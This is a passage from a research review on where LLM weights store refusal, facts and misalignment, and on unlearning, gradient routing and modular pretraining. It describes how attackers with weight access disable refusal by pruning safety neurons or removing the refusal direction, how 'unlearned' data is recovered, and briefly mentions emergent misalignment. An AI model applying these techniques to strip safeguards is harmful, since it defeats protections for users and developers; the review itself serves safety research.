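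On the other reading, the single refusal direction is effective but not specific. Like the alignment directions in the weights, it could be a place where small changes have large effects on both safety and other behavior. Removing it does lower TruthfulQA scores, and Chen and colleagues found many neurons that serve both safety and helpfulness. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) takes a position in between, arguing that safety directions are entangled with unrelated concepts in ordinary activations but become separable when those activations are re-expressed using a sparse dictionary. If that is right, whether safety looks distinct depends on the coordinates a researcher uses.

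The first reading explains more of the evidence. Nadaf's intervention prevented misalignment when applied to the activations but had no effect when applied to the weight gradient, so a result in one space clearly need not hold in the other. But the second reading is hard to rule out, and both could be partly true. A useful experiment would measure how far each kind of update moves activations along the refusal direction. If mathematics training moves them about as far as safety training does, the direction is probably not specific to safety.

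### Conflicts that remain

The most striking disagreements disappear once the question is specified. Removing refusal can require deleting 3% of the weights even if one direction controls refusal, because many weights write to that direction. The nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found are also compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters, because nothing limited the rank of those updates.

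Other conflicts concern the same question and need new experiments. Morris and colleagues disagree with Kulkarni and colleagues over whether training a handful of numbers makes an instruction-tuned Qwen model better at mathematics. To remove refusal from Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues needed 0.32% of the neurons, while Orgad and colleagues succeeded with two sets of weights, one about 2,600 times the size of the other.

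Part of the dispute over refusal comes from treating it as one behavior. Wang and colleagues also tried using the directions for safety refusals to suppress refusals that a prompt had ordered, but the directions had little effect. Finding that one direction is enough for safety refusals is therefore compatible with finding that five are not enough for general refusals. Nobody knows how many directions general refusals need, or whether any fixed set would work.

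Nearly all of these counts are also upper limits. A successful search shows that a set of that size is enough, but a better search could find a smaller one. Random subspaces are the main exception, because training in them almost always fails below the threshold dimension. That threshold is a minimum only for random directions, though, and training in lottery subspaces succeeds with far fewer dimensions.

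## What the counts imply for locating, editing and removing behaviors

If 3% of the weights or a single direction controls a behavior, researchers might hope to locate the behavior, edit it there, and remove it permanently by deleting that part. Most direct tests of these hopes use facts rather than refusal or misalignment. Researchers can easily check whether a model still gives Seattle as the Space Needle's location, and they can plant invented facts in weights they choose.

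### Whether a small count gives a location

Counting the parts that carry a behavior locates it only if few other parts would have done as well. Most of the counts so far don't meet that condition. For example, the lists of safety weights vary with the dataset, and many different weights can write to the same steering direction.

A location can be useful without being unique, because editing a behavior takes only one good place to do it. The practical question is whether knowing where a model stores something helps in choosing where to edit.

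### Causal tracing and the choice of layer

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies activation patching to facts. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, but copies in the original activations at one token and a few neighboring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

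$$\text{effect}=\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the probability recovers to 0.47, for instance, the effect is about 0.51. A large effect means the restored activations carry much of the information about the fact.

Averaged over many facts, the effects were largest in the early to middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues used this result to design ROME, which replaces a fact by making a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

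Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly and found that many appeared to be outside the layers that ROME and its successor edit. They then used ROME at nine layers to make the model give a false answer, such as a wrong city. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

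A larger tracing effect did not predict greater edit success. At layer 6 the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing results to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2%.

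They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing finds where the activations carry a fact during a run, not where changing the weights will alter the answer. The tests covered only short factual prompts and two models that are now old.

### Unlearning in the right place

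One possible reply is that causal tracing is a poor way to find facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They studied unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model lose some knowledge and keep the rest.

The researchers first trained two models, with seven and eight billion weights, on questions about fictitious authors. They then taught each model about additional authors by training only a random 10% of its value vectors, the vectors that single MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Finally, they tried to make each model unlearn the additional authors, once by changing those same vectors and once by changing another random 10%.

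Knowing the right location gave no detectable advantage in unlearning. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, none of the 16 differences approached statistical significance. An experiment with five random seeds could easily miss a small effect, but on the measure that runs from 0 to 1, the averages differed by less than 0.01. Three published methods for locating knowledge did slightly worse on that measure than choosing vectors at random.

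Changing the wrong vectors can work by cancelling what the right ones contribute. Suppose one neuron has learned to write +2 along some direction whenever a prompt mentions a certain author. A second neuron that is active on the same prompts can learn to write −2, which leaves the layer's output as it would have been if the first neuron had not learned this. Lee and colleagues tested something close to this by training the unlearned model to match, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the additional authors. The wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as the right ones.

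In the simple case, however, the first neuron still contains what it learned. Anything that disturbs the second neuron could bring the knowledge back, and a test of the trade-off between forgetting and retention would not reveal this.

### Edits aimed at the lookup stage

Tests for such remnants give different results. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier research into how models recall facts. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain MLP layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that methods like causal tracing favor the extraction components because these strongly and directly affect the output. Editing those components could leave the original fact in the stream for another component to use.

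They trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations of three models with roughly seven to nine billion weights, and identified the lookup layers as those where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers until the models gave the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they made the same edits in components chosen by causal tracing, in random components and in the whole model.

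Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Models with these edits chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the others. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. In the models edited with causal tracing, the classifiers could still identify nearly every athlete's original sport from early layers.

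The advantage didn't hold for every task. When the task was to change the sport of every basketball player, for example, most choices of location worked about equally well. On a broader set of facts, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components were edited, so the relearning result comes from one task.

These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to a prompt. Edits in many places can do that. Location seems to matter more when someone later asks in another format or trains the model again. Identifying the right stage of the computation is what helped here, and the useful location still spanned whole MLP layers, each with over 150 million weights.

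*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) supports this for concepts that models learned in ordinary training. It locates vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts and finds that existing unlearning methods hardly change these vectors and mostly suppress their use when the model runs. Directly deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial prompts.

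### LACUNA: planted data with a known location

Testing whether unlearning removes knowledge from the weights that hold it requires knowing which weights those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models for which this is known. They trained two openly available OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on the personal data of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers.

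They divided the invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. The models then trained on ordinary text mixed with articles, posts, and questions and answers about these people. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group. Three groups supplied the data to forget, and the other three supplied the data to keep.

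The 5% is itself a count of the weights needed, since neither model memorized the data to a usable degree with 1% or 2% of the weights per group. It seems likelier that a few scattered weights are hard to train while the rest stay fixed than that they lacked storage space. Even at 100 bits for each of the 27 attributes in a profile, all 1,200 profiles contain about 3.2 million bits, though the articles and posts contain more than the attributes do. By the estimate of two bits per weight, 1% of a billion weights could hold 20 million bits.

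Boglioni and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on people whose data the models had demonstrably memorized:

- SimNPO trains against the unwanted answers and can change any weight.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change.
- AlphaEdit descends from ROME and edits MLP matrices in early to middle layers.

They compared these with OracleGrad, which is given the true location and changes only the weights there. It makes the unwanted answers less likely and the answers to keep more likely.

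The localization score is the probability that a random weight from the true location shows a stronger sign of unlearning than a random weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. Each method's score uses the most favorable of several measures of those signs. The table shows the results for email addresses.

| Method | Answer tokens still correct, 1B / 7B | Localization score, 1B / 7B | Change in MMLU score, 7B |
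|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63% / 37% | 0.500 / 0.500 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 37% / 2% | 0.500 / 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 18% / 10% | 0.515 / 0.512 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 2% / 2% | 0.915 / 0.911 | −1.5 |

For the other kinds of data, SimNPO left at most 7% of the answer tokens correct, and MemFlex at most 10%. Judged by outputs alone, both methods mostly worked, while AlphaEdit did not. But none of the three concentrated its changes on the weights that held the data. SimNPO also badly damaged the larger model's general knowledge.

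Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the data. They briefly trained each unlearned model to answer questions about other invented people, then prompted it 200 times for the data it was supposed to have lost. Models treated with MemFlex or AlphaEdit output the email addresses of many of the 100 people. SimNPO was more resistant, and OracleGrad was the most resistant. For phone and license numbers, however, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad, despite its poor localization score.

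This is good evidence that a model can stop giving an answer while its weights still hold it. It's weaker evidence that location explains OracleGrad's success, because OracleGrad also had a different training objective from the others, and Boglioni and colleagues report no run of that objective without the restriction to the true location. Lee and colleagues made the controlled comparison but didn't try to recover the knowledge afterwards. A future experiment should use one objective in both the right and the wrong weights, then attempt a recovery.

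### Planted and natural knowledge

The data about the invented people has a known location only because the training procedure confined it to one place. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, and Boglioni and colleagues doubt that dense models always store memories so locally. Lee and colleagues have a similar reservation about the facts they planted.

The shape of the planted location also matters, because its weights are scattered at random through the matrices. A method that selects whole modules, or makes a rank-1 change to a matrix, can't target these weights without also affecting others around them. Natural knowledge may follow the network's structure more closely, as the lookup layers suggest, so a localization score of 0.5 on scattered weights doesn't mean that AlphaEdit or MemFlex would miss natural knowledge by as much. Boglioni and colleagues also planted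 data in whole attention heads and neurons, and found that the models memorized it about equally well. Such models would give the unlearning methods a fairer test.

Behaviors such as refusal also differ from facts in that a model may be able to rebuild them from what remains after removal, whereas it can't work out a phone number it has lost. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights that were necessary for harmful answers, but the answers largely returned after a little training. Correctly locating a behavior therefore doesn't guarantee that it can be removed permanently.

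### Protecting a behavior instead of removing it

Developers want some behaviors, such as refusal, to survive further training. If a small set of weights carries refusal, freezing those weights beforehand might protect it. But Wei and colleagues found that freezing gave refusal in Llama-2-chat only limited protection.

Cancellation can explain the failure. The frozen weights may contribute to refusal exactly as before while training changes the unfrozen ones to counteract that contribution. A set of weights that is necessary for a behavior is necessary only in the current model, and further training can change that model.

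Another approach is to make refusal depend on more parts of the network. The training method in *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) first identifies the neurons whose activity differs most between harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. It then silences these neurons in stages, starting with the most important, while training the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers. By the last stage all of them are silent, so any refusal has to come from the rest of the network. The method then switches them back on.

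They tried this on four models with two to eight billion weights. The scores below measure how well an attacker with access to the weights can disable refusal, from 0 (the model refuses or gives nothing useful) to 1 (it gives a specific and convincing harmful answer).

| Model | Pruning safety neurons, before → after | Removing the refusal direction, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
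| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Letting the attacker prune three times as many neurons raised the scores after treatment only to 0.25–0.39. The models refused hardly any more harmless requests than before.

Extra safety training alone doesn't explain this. On Gemma, the full method lowered the pruning score to 0.23, while the same training lowered it only to 0.52 with no neurons silenced and to 0.50 with random neurons silenced. Silencing all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, apparently because the model then had too little refusal left to build on.

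Because attacks that rely on refusal being concentrated fail, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko infer that refusal has become more distributed, but they acknowledge that they don't measure the distribution directly. They also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, the threat that freezing failed to stop.

### Choosing the location before training

Instead of searching a finished model for a capability, developers can decide in advance where it should go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which parts of a network learn from which data. In its simplest form, training on an example $x$ changes the weights by

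$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m(x)$ is a mask that depends on the kind of example. The whole network still processes the text, but only the weights with a 1 in the mask learn from it. *LACUNA* plants its data in this way. Cloud and colleagues themselves mostly blocked the gradient at chosen activations, which has a similar effect.

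In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million weights so that, wherever the next word was "California", the training gradient could pass through only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. Adding to that entry after training made the model write about California. The entry had also become associated with words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had not restricted the gradients for those words. An ordinary steering vector has hundreds or thousands of entries whose values someone has to find, while this experiment needed only one because the researchers had designed the training that way.

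They also tried to confine knowledge of virology in a model with 700 million weights. They sent what the model learned from 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. At first, the deletion raised the loss on general text even more than the loss on virology, but a short period of retraining on general text fixed most of the damage. After further training on two virology documents, the loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text.

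The main alternative to routing is data filtering, which keeps unwanted text out of training but misses any that nobody has labeled. Routing can partly make up for missing labels through what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen region has learned useful features from labeled text, it also helps predict related unlabeled text, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

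In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Articles labeled as biology changed only the dedicated weights. On some of the other articles, the model ran with those weights switched off, so it learned to work without them. After the dedicated weights were deleted, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data that were equally good at other subjects. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

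A model trained normally and then treated with a conventional unlearning method needed 13 million tokens of biology text to regain the lost knowledge. The routed model needed 92 million, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. In smaller models of 8 to 64 million weights, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into other weights as model size increased.

In *Modular pretraining enables access control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and on four specialized subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Each subject had its own removable module, made of extra neurons in every MLP layer. By deleting modules, they could make the model perform much like any of five models trained on differently filtered data, and the removal held up against fine-tuning. In a separate series of models with up to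 five billion weights, removal became more effective with size relative to a model trained on everything, but larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subject in absolute terms.

Training a model on filtered data and then adding the sensitive knowledge in LoRA adapters is simpler, and it did about as well in the main tests. The modules did better when several were active at once, and also when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they measured only how well the models predict text, not whether the models can carry out dangerous tasks.

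Most of these results concern knowledge, which can be labeled by subject. The closest to a behavior comes from a toy experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach two kinds of square on a small grid, using a separate module for each. They could then use only the module for the wanted kind, even when as few as 1% of the squares were labeled. None of the language-model experiments confined refusal or emergent misalignment, and it's unclear what text one would label to do so. A capability that depends on general skills would also be hard to delete without harming those skills.

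### Cheap monitoring, correction and undoing

When only a few directions carry a behavior, monitoring it takes little compute. Reading one direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct takes 5,120 multiplications per token, while running the model takes roughly 14 billion. This can reveal problems that the misalignment score misses, as the toxic persona latent did in GPT-4o, but it detects only causes that act through that direction. Monitoring may be more dependable when designers have confined a capability to a known module, a use that Cloud and colleagues suggest.

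Correcting a behavior can also take little data, as when about 120 good examples reversed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The same property makes the correction easier to undo. If moving one coordinate up makes a model refuse, moving it down makes it comply, and neither change is harder than the other. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can keep control of the final setting, but once the weights are public, that control passes to whoever modifies them last.

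The difference between elicitation and teaching therefore matters for safety. A little training can bring back suppressed knowledge because the model still has it. Knowledge that the model never acquired, or lost when a module was deleted, has to be taught, which took 92 million tokens in the biology experiment.
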